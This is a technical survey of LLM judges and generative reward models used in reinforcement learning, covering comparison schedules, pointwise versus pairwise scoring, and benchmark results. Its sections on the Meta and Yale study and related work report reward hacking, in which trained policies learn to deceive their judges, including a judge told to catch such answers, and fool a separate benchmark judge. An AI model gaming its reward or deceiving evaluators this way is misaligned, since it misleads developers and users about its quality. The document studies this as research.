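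*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the knockout depend less on luck. It trains agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning. Under a random draw, good answers can knock each other out early, so the method first compares each answer with one that the policy wrote by greedy decoding and ranks them all by the resulting scores. The knockout then pairs the top seed with the bottom one, the second with the second from bottom, and so on. Average scores from earlier matches determine the order of answers that go out in the same round. With eight answers, including the greedy one, this takes 14 comparisons.

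Zhang and colleagues report that the seeded knockout, which needs fewer comparisons, is nearly as accurate as a full round-robin. But they measure accuracy against the round-robin's results, so the test shows how well the knockout reproduces the same judge's full ranking, not whether that ranking is right.

Other schedules save less. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) has small groups of answers compete, with the winners advancing, and uses 21 judge calls per prompt instead of 28. Training time fell from 88.59 hours to 67.77. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a Swiss-style schedule, which pairs answers with similar records and eliminates none. Eight answers play five rounds of four matches, or 20 comparisons. With six answers, the same rule produces all 15 possible pairs, so it saves no comparisons.

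### Fitting Bradley-Terry scores

When answers face different opponents, their win rates depend partly on how strong those opponents are. An answer that wins half its matches against strong opponents may be better than one that wins every match against weak ones. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new answer with the current best, worst and median ones, so opponents differ by design. It corrects for this by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts.

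The formula is the one behind scalar reward models, but here there is no model to train. Each answer $i$ simply gets its own number $s_i$, fitted afresh for each prompt so that the verdicts become as probable as possible. In the version by Wu and colleagues, the scores minimise

$$L(s) = -\sum_{\text{matches}} \alpha \log \sigma\big(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i s_i^2.$$

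The weight $\alpha$ is 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the judge labeled its preference slight, clear or strong. This weighting restores some of the information that win rates lose. The last term keeps the scores finite. Without it, the score of an unbeaten answer would grow without bound, since a higher score would always make its wins more probable.

However, fitting can't resolve contradictory verdicts. In the four-answer example with equal weights, B, C and D have interchangeable records, so they get the same score, and A gets a higher one. GRPO turns A's score into +1.73 and the others into −0.58, as before, regardless of the size of A's lead.

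### What the comparisons cost

The methods need the following numbers of judge calls for a group of eight answers. Judging each pair in both orders to cancel position bias doubles the count.

| Method | Calls, one order | Calls, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 8 | |
| One reference answer | 8 | 16 |
| Knockout | 7 | 14 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 28 |
| Swiss-style schedule | 20 | 40 |
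| Every pair | 28 | 56 |
| Four random opponents each | 32 | 64 |

The gap in the number of calls widens with group size. For 16 answers, pointwise scoring takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders.

In the Meta and Yale study, which used groups of eight, training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware. This is plausible because comparing every pair takes 3.5 times as many calls as pointwise judging, or seven times as many if each pair is judged in both orders, and each call has two answers to read. The study's main pointwise runs took about 120 hours, using four eight-GPU machines for the policy and another four for the judge. A run six times as long would take a month. Liu and colleagues therefore kept their pairwise experiments small, although the reasoning version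 of the pairwise judge produced a policy that scored highly with their gold judge.

### Scoring one answer at a time

Pointwise judges avoid these conversions, but whole-number scores often tie. Liu and colleagues reduce ties by using the expected score. Their judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 9, and if $p(x)$ is the probability it assigns to score $x$, the reward is

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x).$$

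Suppose the judge gives one answer a 10% chance of a 6, 60% of a 7 and 30% of an 8, and gives another answer 5%, 50% and 45%. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.2 and 7.4. A reasoning judge may put almost all the probability on one score once it has written its argument, just as it does with a pairwise verdict. Averaging the scores from several separately sampled judgments avoids this problem but requires more calls to the judge.

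Zhang and colleagues have a more basic objection to pointwise scores. As a policy improves, its answers become more alike and their scores bunch together, perhaps between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers scored one group of answers repeatedly, the scores varied about as much between repeats as between answers. GRPO then magnifies this noise, because it gives scores of 8.0, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.1 the same advantages as 2, 2, 9 and 9.

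Win rates share this weakness. They spread eight nearly identical answers over the full range from 0 to 1, so unreliable verdicts also become large advantages. Pairwise judging helps only if the judge detects small differences better when it compares two answers than when it scores each one alone.

DeepSeek-GRM compromises by scoring a whole set of answers in one call. *IRPM* objects that such scores can shift when the set changes. That matters little for GRPO if the whole group of answers fits in one prompt, since GRPO compares answers only within a group.

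### IRPM

Two pointwise judges from January 2026 are designed to match the accuracy of pairwise judging with less computation. Both learn from ordinary preference pairs, so nobody has to label individual answers with scores.

IRPM reads one answer, writes a critique, and ends with a score from 0 to 10. In training, it judges the chosen answer four times and the rejected answer four times. Each judgment of the chosen answer earns +1 if its score is higher than the rejected answer's average, and −1 otherwise. Each judgment of the rejected answer earns +1 if its score is lower than the chosen answer's average, and −1 otherwise. If the chosen answer scores 8, 7, 5 and 8 and the rejected one 6, 4, 7 and 5, the averages are 7 and 5.5. Only the 5 for the chosen answer and the 7 for the rejected one earn −1. When annotators marked the preference as strong, earning +1 also requires the score to differ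 from the other answer's average by more than a point.

Using the Bradley-Terry probability as the reward made training collapse. The reward always increased when the judge widened the gap between the two answers' scores, even if it had already ranked them correctly, so its scores drifted towards the extremes.

*IRPM* compares the result with a scalar model and a pairwise judge, all trained from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs. The last column gives the number of calls needed to score eight answers.

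| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Calls for eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 74.3 | 68.9 | 8, with no text to write |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3 | 71.1 | 28 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 8 |
| IRPM, average of 2 scores | 84.0 | 75.1 | 16 |
| IRPM, average of 8 scores | 84.8 | 77.7 | 64 |

With one score per answer, IRPM loses 4.7 points on RM-Bench, too many to be noise. Its 3.5-point lead on JudgeBench could be chance. Averaging two scores nearly closes the RM-Bench gap and takes fewer calls than comparing every pair. Part of that gain comes from breaking ties, which fall from 5.1% to 1.5% of RM-Bench comparisons. Averaging eight scores adds less than a point on RM-Bench and takes more calls than judging every pair in both orders.

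The table also includes a matched comparison with a scalar model. Using a single score, IRPM beats that model by more than 5 points on both benchmarks. Reasoning may account for only part of this lead. In a version based on Qwen3-8B, removing the critique lowered the average over the two benchmarks by 2.4 points.

*IRPM* also reports measured times for training a policy with each kind of reward model, again with the same base and hardware.

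| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy | Scoring time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

IRPM takes 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saves 61 hours on each policy a developer trains. The scalar model is still the fastest, taking less than half of IRPM's total time.

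### CE-RM

*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of pointwise judging. A judge that makes up its criteria while reading an answer may hold two answers to different standards. The paper's 4-billion-parameter judge writes its criteria from the question alone, then applies the same list to every answer and scores each from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Scoring eight answers therefore takes one set of criteria and eight judgments.

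Before training their model, Hu and colleagues tested the idea by prompting a much larger one, Qwen3-Max. Shared criteria scored higher than criteria written with the answer in view by 0.3 points on RewardBench, 1.0 on RewardBench 2 and 1.5 on RM-Bench. They conclude that sharing helps more as the number of answers per question rises from two to four to six. But the gaps are small, and the three benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

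Training began with about 2,200 examples distilled from Qwen3-Max, followed by reinforcement learning on 5,700 of Skywork's older pairs. For each pair, the judge writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to score both answers twice. If one set leads to scores of 7.5 and 6 for the chosen answer and 6.5 and 5 for the rejected one, the chosen answer wins three of the four match-ups, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. The reward for each judgment of the chosen answer is the share of rejected scores it beats, which is 1 for the 7.5 and 0.5 for the 6.

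| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-RM 4B | 89.0 | 79.8 | 73.7 | 69.7 |
| CE-RM 4B, average of 4 scores | 90.0 | 83.2 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B (pairwise) | 91.2 | 82.8 | 75.1 | 67.9 |

When CE-RM scores each answer once, it trails a pairwise judge eight times its size by 1.4 to 3.0 points on three benchmarks and leads on the fourth. Its lead there is doubtful, because Hu and colleagues measured the pairwise judge's score themselves and got 67.9, while *IRPM* lists 75.3 for the same model. Averaging four scores per answer brings CE-RM level with or ahead of the pairwise judge on most of the table, but it takes 32 judgments for eight answers, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair once.

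Hu and colleagues used CE-RM, a pointwise judge, to train policies, which improved. On RewardBench 2, CE-RM gets 74.6 with one score per answer and 76.3 with four, about level with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. Hu and colleagues didn't train a pairwise judge from the same base model and data, so their results can't show how much accuracy pointwise scoring loses.

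## A controlled test of judges as the reward for training

Judge benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training keeps changing its answers as it learns to score higher with the judge. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether reasoning judges also make better rewards. They treated the scores of one strong model, the gold judge, as the truth throughout. They could then measure how closely smaller judges agreed with it and how highly it rated the policies trained with those judges.

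### The gold judge and the judges trained on its scores

The gold judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It reads a prompt and one answer, reasons at its highest effort setting, and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Because its reasoning is visible, other judges can learn from the reasoning as well as the scores. Liu and colleagues ruled out a Qwen3 model for this role because all the judges they planned to train were Qwen3 models.

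The training set had about 164,000 scored answers from Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts with answers from many language models. Verdict-only judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned by supervised fine-tuning to output the score and nothing else. Reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning and score, and then went through GRPO. If the gold judge's score is $s$ and the trained judge's is $\hat{s}$, the GRPO reward is

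$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81},$$

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. A score that is two points off earns 0.95, and a judgment without a valid score earns −1.

The judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies, the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used GRPO on about 117,000 other prompts from the same collection and lasted up to 1,200 steps. As training progressed, the training judge and the gold judge both scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. If the training judge's scores rise while the gold judge's fall, the policy is reward hacking, which means it is raising its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

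### Similar agreement, opposite results

Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out answers, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is what that average would be if the scores were paired at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The paper multiplies alpha by 100, so its figures could be mistaken for accuracies.

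The 14B verdict-only judge scores 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge 85.9. If the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the judges' typical errors would be 1.5 and 1.6 points. The paper gives no error bars, and a gap of 1.9 is near the limit of what can be detected with 738 answers. This evidence suggests that the two judges are about equal or that the larger one is better.

Policies trained with the verdict-only judge as the reward eventually earned close to the maximum score from it, but the gold judge's scores for them rose at first and then collapsed. Policies trained with the 4B reasoning judge also earned close to the maximum from their judge, and the gold judge's scores for them rose and ended high.

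The same mismatch runs through the study's other pointwise judges:

| Judge | Training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies, as rated by the gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B verdict-only | supervised | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B verdict-only, given rubrics | supervised | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| 4B reasoning | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | high scores |
| 8B reasoning | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | high scores |
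| 4B reasoning | reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning | reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, medium effort | distilled from shorter reasoning | 86.0 | in between |
| 8B reasoning, low effort | distilled from very short reasoning | 79.9 | reward hacking |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking. Three others had agreement between 85.9 and 86.0, but each produced a different outcome.

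One reason is that the agreement test measures average error on ordinary answers, while training pushes the policy toward the answers the judge overrates most. Suppose a judge badly overrates one kind of answer that makes up 1 in 10,000 of what the policy writes. A test of 738 answers would miss it 93% of the time. A full training run involves at least 1.2 million answers, so the policy would produce it more than a hundred times, and each high reward would make such answers more common. The judges' training and test answers also came from other models, so the test is even less informative about how well the judges score what a policy writes after a thousand steps of training.

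Making the verdict-only judge larger delayed the collapse and raised the peak before it, but training still ended in severe reward hacking at every judge size. Liu and colleagues also penalised the Llama policy for drifting from its starting point, but none of the four penalty strengths they tried prevented reward hacking with the 14B judge.

The reasoning judge's advantage doesn't obviously come from greater computation. The 8B reasoning judge writes about 980 tokens per answer. If the 4B version writes as much, and the prompt and answer together take 1,000 tokens, the 14B verdict-only judge does about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per answer as the 4B reasoning judge. The 4B verdict-only judge does about half as much. The 4B reasoning judge may be slower than the 14B verdict-only judge despite doing less arithmetic, because it writes its tokens one at a time.

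Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge (1.7B) also got worse according to the gold judge, but their scores peaked higher and then fell less than those of policies trained with the 1.7B verdict-only judge.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

The reasoning judges were trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning, so their success could come from either. Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning helped mainly with formatting. After distillation alone, 5 to 10% of judgments were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself or never stopped. Reinforcement learning cut this to below 1%.

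That is unsurprising given the reward formula. If four of eight sampled judgments match the gold score, three are one point off and one is malformed, the advantages are +0.39 for an exact match, +0.37 for a near miss and −2.65 for the malformed judgment. Almost all of the training signal then concerns format. At the malformed rates above, between a third and somewhat over half of all groups of eight would contain at least one malformed judgment. GRPO gives accuracy its full weight only in the remaining groups.

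To see whether distillation was necessary, Liu and colleagues trained 4B and 8B judges by reinforcement learning alone. Without distillation, agreement fell from 85.9 to 85.1 at 4B and from 89.3 to 86.0 at 8B. Policies trained with these judges showed the same reward hacking as those trained with verdict-only judges. At 4B, the distilled judge gave a reward that the gold judge endorsed and the other judge's reward failed, though the two differed by only 0.8 points in agreement.

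Learning to reason through reinforcement learning gave no protection without examples of the gold judge's reasoning, which is the study's most important result for the claim that reinforcement learning makes better judges. J1 and JudgeLRM also skipped distillation, so their benchmark scores may be poor evidence of how they would perform as rewards. The study doesn't include policies trained with a judge that had distillation alone, so these experiments can't show how such a judge would compare with the full recipe. It might do nearly as well if the second stage fixed only formatting.

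Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning may be critical, and that supervising only its final scores is not enough. Other work supports this indirectly. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) finds that judges rewarded only for correct verdicts increasingly give reasons that differ from people's. Adding a reward for matching human reasons raised agreement with those reasons from 25% to 37%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* offers an explanation. A judge choosing between two responses can easily be right for the wrong reason, whereas a model rarely reaches the right answer to a maths problem through bad reasoning, because so many wrong answers are possible. A judge is less likely to guess the right score from 0 to 9 than the better of two responses, but a near miss still earns almost full reward.

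A simpler possible explanation is that the distilled judge became a better copy of this particular gold judge without becoming a better judge in general. It learned from hundreds of words of the gold judge's reasoning for each answer, while the other judges learned from a single number. Distilling from one model and using a different one as the gold judge would separate these explanations, but the study didn't do this.

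### Reasoning length, rubrics and pairwise judging

Liu and colleagues varied the length of reasoning by running the gold judge at three effort settings and distilling an 8B judge from each.

| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | 125,000 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | 165,000 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | 164,000 |

For the low- and medium-effort settings, they kept only examples where the gold judge made the same decision as it did at high effort. Policies trained with the low-effort judge earned high rewards from it sooner and showed more severe reward hacking. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained with the high-effort judge.

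Longer reasoning was therefore associated with better rewards, but the judges also differed in other ways. The gold judge scored the policies at high effort, the same process that the judge with the longest reasoning had learned from. The low-effort judge had about a quarter fewer examples, and the filter had removed the cases where brief reasoning led to a different score, which were probably the hard ones.

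Rubrics were a less resource-intensive way to pass on some of the gold judge's reasoning. For each prompt, the gold judge wrote a list of criteria, which the 14B verdict-only judge received in both judge training and policy training. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for an untrained 14B judge and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the trained one, but the trained judge's policies still ended in reward hacking. The criteria evidently weren't enough when the judge still had to score the answer immediately.

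A smaller experiment used 8B pairwise judges to train the Llama policy, with win rates as rewards. Here static accuracy did predict the better reward:

| 8B pairwise judge | Verdict-only | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| After judge training | 90.0 | 94.8 |

These figures are the percentage of pairs on which the judge chose the same answer as the gold judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge did very well when the gold judge compared its answers with GPT-4o's, but training with the verdict-only judge again led to severe reward hacking.

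Both reasoning and training on the gold judge's labels mattered. When Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without training it to judge, the rewards it gave rose quickly, but the policies' scores from the gold judge showed only limited improvement.

### How the policies earned their high scores

Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from the high-scoring Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to deceive the judge. The policy consistently used the same strategy, writing answers designed to get a high score from a model rather than to help the user.

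The gold judge's prompt already included an instruction to look for answers crafted to win high scores and rate them as very poor. Liu and colleagues then rewrote the prompt in several ways to target this strategy specifically, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The timing of the gains suggests how much of the apparent success came from deception. When policies were trained with reasoning judges, their scores from the gold judge rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Liu and colleagues think this is when the policies discovered effective strategies. The faster rise makes reasoning judges look best, but it is therefore probably the least useful part for anyone who wants a better chatbot. The slower rise before it may reflect real improvement, but the study has no human ratings to confirm this.

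The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The benchmark has 250 creative writing prompts and 500 hard prompts on subjects such as software engineering and maths. The scores below include the benchmark's correction for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
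| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pointwise 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

By these numbers, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 matched o3, one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models of 2025. Without the style correction, the pairwise version scored 99.2 and 97.2, well ahead of every other model. Liu and colleagues confirm that this policy also relied on deceptive outputs. The two policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the evidence that the deception carries over to GPT-4.1 comes from one starting model.

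### Whether the result favours reasoning judges

The experiment measured success by how highly the gold judge rated the trained policies, and only the distilled reasoning judges reliably produced policies that it rated highly. The verdict-only judges had weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, so the gold judge's scores fell once the policies exploited them. The distilled judges seem to have inherited both the gold judge's preferences and its blind spots. A reward that followed the gold judge this closely would be exactly what a developer needs if the gold judge could never be fooled.

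Both kinds of training ended badly for users, though, and the failure with reasoning judges is harder to notice. A developer who checks the policy with a stronger model during training would see the verdict-only run going wrong and could go back to an earlier checkpoint. In the run with reasoning judges, the stronger model's scores keep rising and a popular benchmark with a different judge seems to confirm them, so someone would have to read the answers to find the problem.

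A fairer comparison would use the best policy from each run before it began to deceive its judge. A verdict-only judge with early stopping might then look much more competitive. The 1.7B judges provide a little evidence on this, since the policies trained with both kinds of judge eventually declined, and the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked higher. But that peak was also measured by the gold judge, and the paper doesn't report whether the answers at that point were honest.

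The study therefore supports using distilled reasoning to copy a stronger judge into a smaller one. It doesn't show that people would prefer the policies the smaller judge trains, and it is strong evidence against relying only on language models to check a policy that other language models have trained.

Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on deceptive answers, updating their prompts and rubrics, and combining several judges, though combining judges may not help much. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) trained a policy on school maths problems, using the policy's own verdicts as the reward, and then showed its wrong answers to judges from three model families. Even when all three had to approve, 55% of the wrong answers passed, up from 44% before the training. Having the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's cut its acceptance of wrong answers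 from 72% to 1%. RM-R1 follows a similar procedure for maths and code, but a request for an essay has no single answer for the judge to commit to.

### Limits and related experiments

The study uses gpt-oss-120b as its only gold judge and has no human ratings, so every result depends on that model's preferences and weaknesses. Liu and colleagues seem to have trained each policy once per setting. The main pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because it recurs across three policies and several judge sizes, but smaller differences, such as that between medium and high effort, are less certain. The paper shows the policies' progress only as curves, which makes exact comparisons difficult.

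The study does not compare the reasoning judges with a scalar model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The verdict-only judges are the closest substitute, but they were trained to output a score from 0 to 9, while a scalar model learns from preferences between answers and has no maximum score. Policies in this study drove the verdict-only judges' scores to the maximum, where the differences between answers nearly vanish and GRPO magnifies the remaining noise. A scalar model might fail later or in another way. The experiment therefore provides evidence on whether reasoning makes a judge a better reward, but leaves open whether generative judges make better rewards than scalar models.

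An experiment with an answer key doesn't have to rely on a gold judge that can be fooled. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained small policies on school maths problems, rewarded by untrained judges that gave a verdict immediately. In one case, the share of held-out answers that the judge approved rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. None of the 12 combinations of judge and policy improved accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.

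Wang also found that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. This static accuracy may have predicted more here because Wang tested the judges on the policies' own answers, whereas Liu and colleagues used answers from other models.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the closest comparable study, found largely the opposite, with verdict-only judges training better policies than reasoning judges in seven of eight matched settings. Its reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning but without distillation, which also failed in the Meta and Yale study. Its gold judge gives a verdict without reasoning, while gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in the Meta and Yale study, reasons at length. In both studies, then, the judges that trained better policies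 were the ones that worked most like the gold judge.

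## Other results from training policies with judges

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results in best-of-N sampling and in training. A benchmark that predicted training results would save developers a lot of work. An 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 8 minutes to run through RewardBench 2, whereas each run that used a reward model of that size to train a policy took two days on 16 GPUs. In the Meta and Yale study, however, static agreement with the gold judge predicted little about training results.

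### What RewardBench 2 scores predict

RewardBench 2 compared 113 reward models using best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained only by supervised fine-tuning, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, most of them with checkable answers. Each reward model then ranked the 16, and its top-ranked answer counted as the final answer. Scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on the seven tests, so they account for about three-quarters of the variation. The benchmark's factuality section was the best single predictor.

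That result depends on a fairly weak model writing the answers. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger chat models, but these got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less.

The link to training is much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with 17 scalar reward models, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO). The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

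| Scalar models used as the reward | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base, trained only on Skywork's pairs | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

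Over the first two rows, benchmark scores and PPO results have a correlation of 0.88, almost entirely because of three models that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on reversed labels. For the nine ordinary models, the correlation is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The best policy came from a reward model that scores only 55.6 on the benchmark. A very low score is therefore a useful warning, but above about 50, higher scores did not predict better PPO results.

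More surprisingly, the reward model in the last row raised the policy only from 54.1 to 54.5, even though it had the highest benchmark score, 72.9, and made the best choices in best-of-N sampling. It started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy belonged to the Tulu family. Both descend from the same Llama base model, so a difference in later training was enough to make the reward ineffective. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and the gap remained. Reward models trained on unfamiliar prompts did better, but still finished 1 to 4 points behind the nine in the first row.

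Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model, instead of downloading the model itself. They also cite earlier work showing that a reward model can rank answers correctly but still provide a weak training signal if it gives them nearly equal scores. This should matter less with GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group.

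All 17 reward models in these experiments are scalar, so the results can't show whether a judge that writes its reasoning is equally sensitive to the policy's family. The PPO figures also come from the best checkpoint of each set of runs, which would hide any reward hacking that began later.

### STEP-GRM against scalar models

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* has the most direct comparison between a reinforcement-learned judge and scalar models as teachers. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by DPO on preferences from several sources, including its own judge, STEP-GRM. Language models scored the resulting policies on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval, a similar test that also has a length-corrected version. The first column below is each teacher's average score on RewardBench and RM-Bench, assuming the policy experiment used the same version of each model as the paper's benchmark table.

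| Source of preferences | Benchmarks | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.6 | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 | 37.7 |
| ArmoRM (scalar) | 79.1 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 42.2 |
| Skywork, 2024 (scalar) | 80.6 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 | 47.1 |
| RubricRM (judge with rubrics) | 76.3 | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 | 47.1 |
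| STEP-GRM 4B | 79.7 | 53.3 | 46.2 | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| STEP-GRM 8B | 81.5 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 42.1 | 48.8 |

The 8B judge's policy beats the scalar Skywork model's by 1.7 points on average, while the 4B judge's policy is 0.2 points behind. The gain over the starting policy holds up under length control, which supports the paper's argument that the gains reflect better answers, not longer ones. But the 8B judge's lead over the Skywork model on AlpacaEval shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.6 under length control, so longer answers may account for most of that lead. The paper gives no error bars for these policies, and the 8B judge's 1.5-point lead on Arena-Hard is small enough to be noise.

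The scalar opponent is also old. It belongs to Skywork's first generation, and the paper trained no policy with Skywork-Reward-V2.

Benchmark scores barely predict the order of the policies in this table, with a correlation of only about 0.1 across the six sources. GPT-4o and the 4B STEP-GRM are level on the benchmarks, but the policies trained on their labels finish 9.2 points apart, and the one trained on GPT-4o's labels is worse than the policy it started from. This may be partly because GPT-4o compared answers side by side in the benchmark test but scored them one at a time when labelling preferences for DPO.

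STEP-GRM is meant to fix a weakness of rewarding a judge only for its verdicts. On a set of pairs with written human feedback, reinforcement learning with this reward raised the judge's accuracy from 72.8 to 74.9 but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6 to 54.3. Rewarding the criteria as well, and guiding the judge's choice of them during training, raised these figures to 76.7 and 65.8. The paper concludes that more reliable judging leads to better policies. But it didn't train a policy with the verdict-only judge, so its policy results can't show whether the extra supervision made the policies better.

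DPO is also an easier test for a judge than the one in the Meta and Yale study, because the policy learns from a fixed set of labelled answers and can't keep being trained towards new answers that the judge overrates. Hu and colleagues note that most generative judges have been tested with DPO because they compare pairs of answers, which suits DPO better than GRPO.

### CE-RM and judges used with GRPO

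Hu and colleagues used GRPO instead, because their judge, CE-RM, scores one answer at a time. They trained Qwen3-8B for 250 steps on 50,000 prompts from the Tulu 3 collection. They compared CE-RM with CompassJudger-1, which is older and eight times as large, and with a version of CE-RM that writes new criteria for every answer. They didn't include a scalar model. The results below are for groups of eight answers and are corrected for style. The benchmark column averages five reward-model benchmarks.

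| Reward | Benchmarks | Arena-Hard v0.1 | v2, hard prompts | v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger-1 32B | 56.5 | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| CE-RM without shared criteria | | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM 4B | 77.4 | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

CE-RM produces the best policy on all three tests. Judging by the paper's 95% intervals of about ±2 points or less, all three leads over CompassJudger-1 are larger than the noise from the choice of test prompts. But with groups of four, the lead on the first test is only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

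CompassJudger-1 scores low on JudgeBench (42.3) and PPE Correctness (48.0), but the policy trained with it gained almost three-quarters as much on the first test as the policy trained with CE-RM. Ties may explain much of this mismatch. A pointwise judge gets no credit on these benchmarks when it gives two answers the same score, but in GRPO a tie doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction.

Sharing one set of criteria across a group of answers added 4.7 to 9.2 points in this experiment. When Hu and colleagues tested the same idea on benchmarks by prompting a larger model, it added at most 1.5 points. The two tests used different judges, but the larger effect in training makes sense because GRPO depends on comparing several answers to the same prompt by a common standard.

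Averaging four scores per answer also helped. With groups of four answers, it raised the three results from 75.7, 16.3 and 42.9 to 78.3, 17.6 and 48.0, about the same as groups of eight with one score per answer. Averaging takes 16 judgments per prompt, while the larger groups take 8 but require the policy to write twice as many answers.

The creative writing score is somewhat suspicious. It more than tripled, to about twice the score of the larger Qwen3-14B, while the score on hard prompts rose by 8.4 points. In the Meta and Yale study, a policy that had learned to deceive its judges also did far better on creative writing than on hard prompts. CE-RM's policy may write better stories, but we can't tell from a score given by another language model.

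Training also ended earlier than in the Meta and Yale study, where the deception seems to have taken hold only after step 700. Hu and colleagues stopped at step 250, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes a policy run of only 90 steps. Step sizes vary between studies, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but short runs are less likely to reveal reward hacking that develops slowly.

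### Skill-RM and instruction following

Judges can become better rewards without further training. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B model a written procedure for judging. The model could also use rubrics, checklists and a tool for running Python code when needed. (Tao Chen led this work, which is separate from RM-R1 and JudgeLRM.) They used this judge with GRPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT to follow instructions.

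| Policy | IFEval | IFBench | AdvancedIF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
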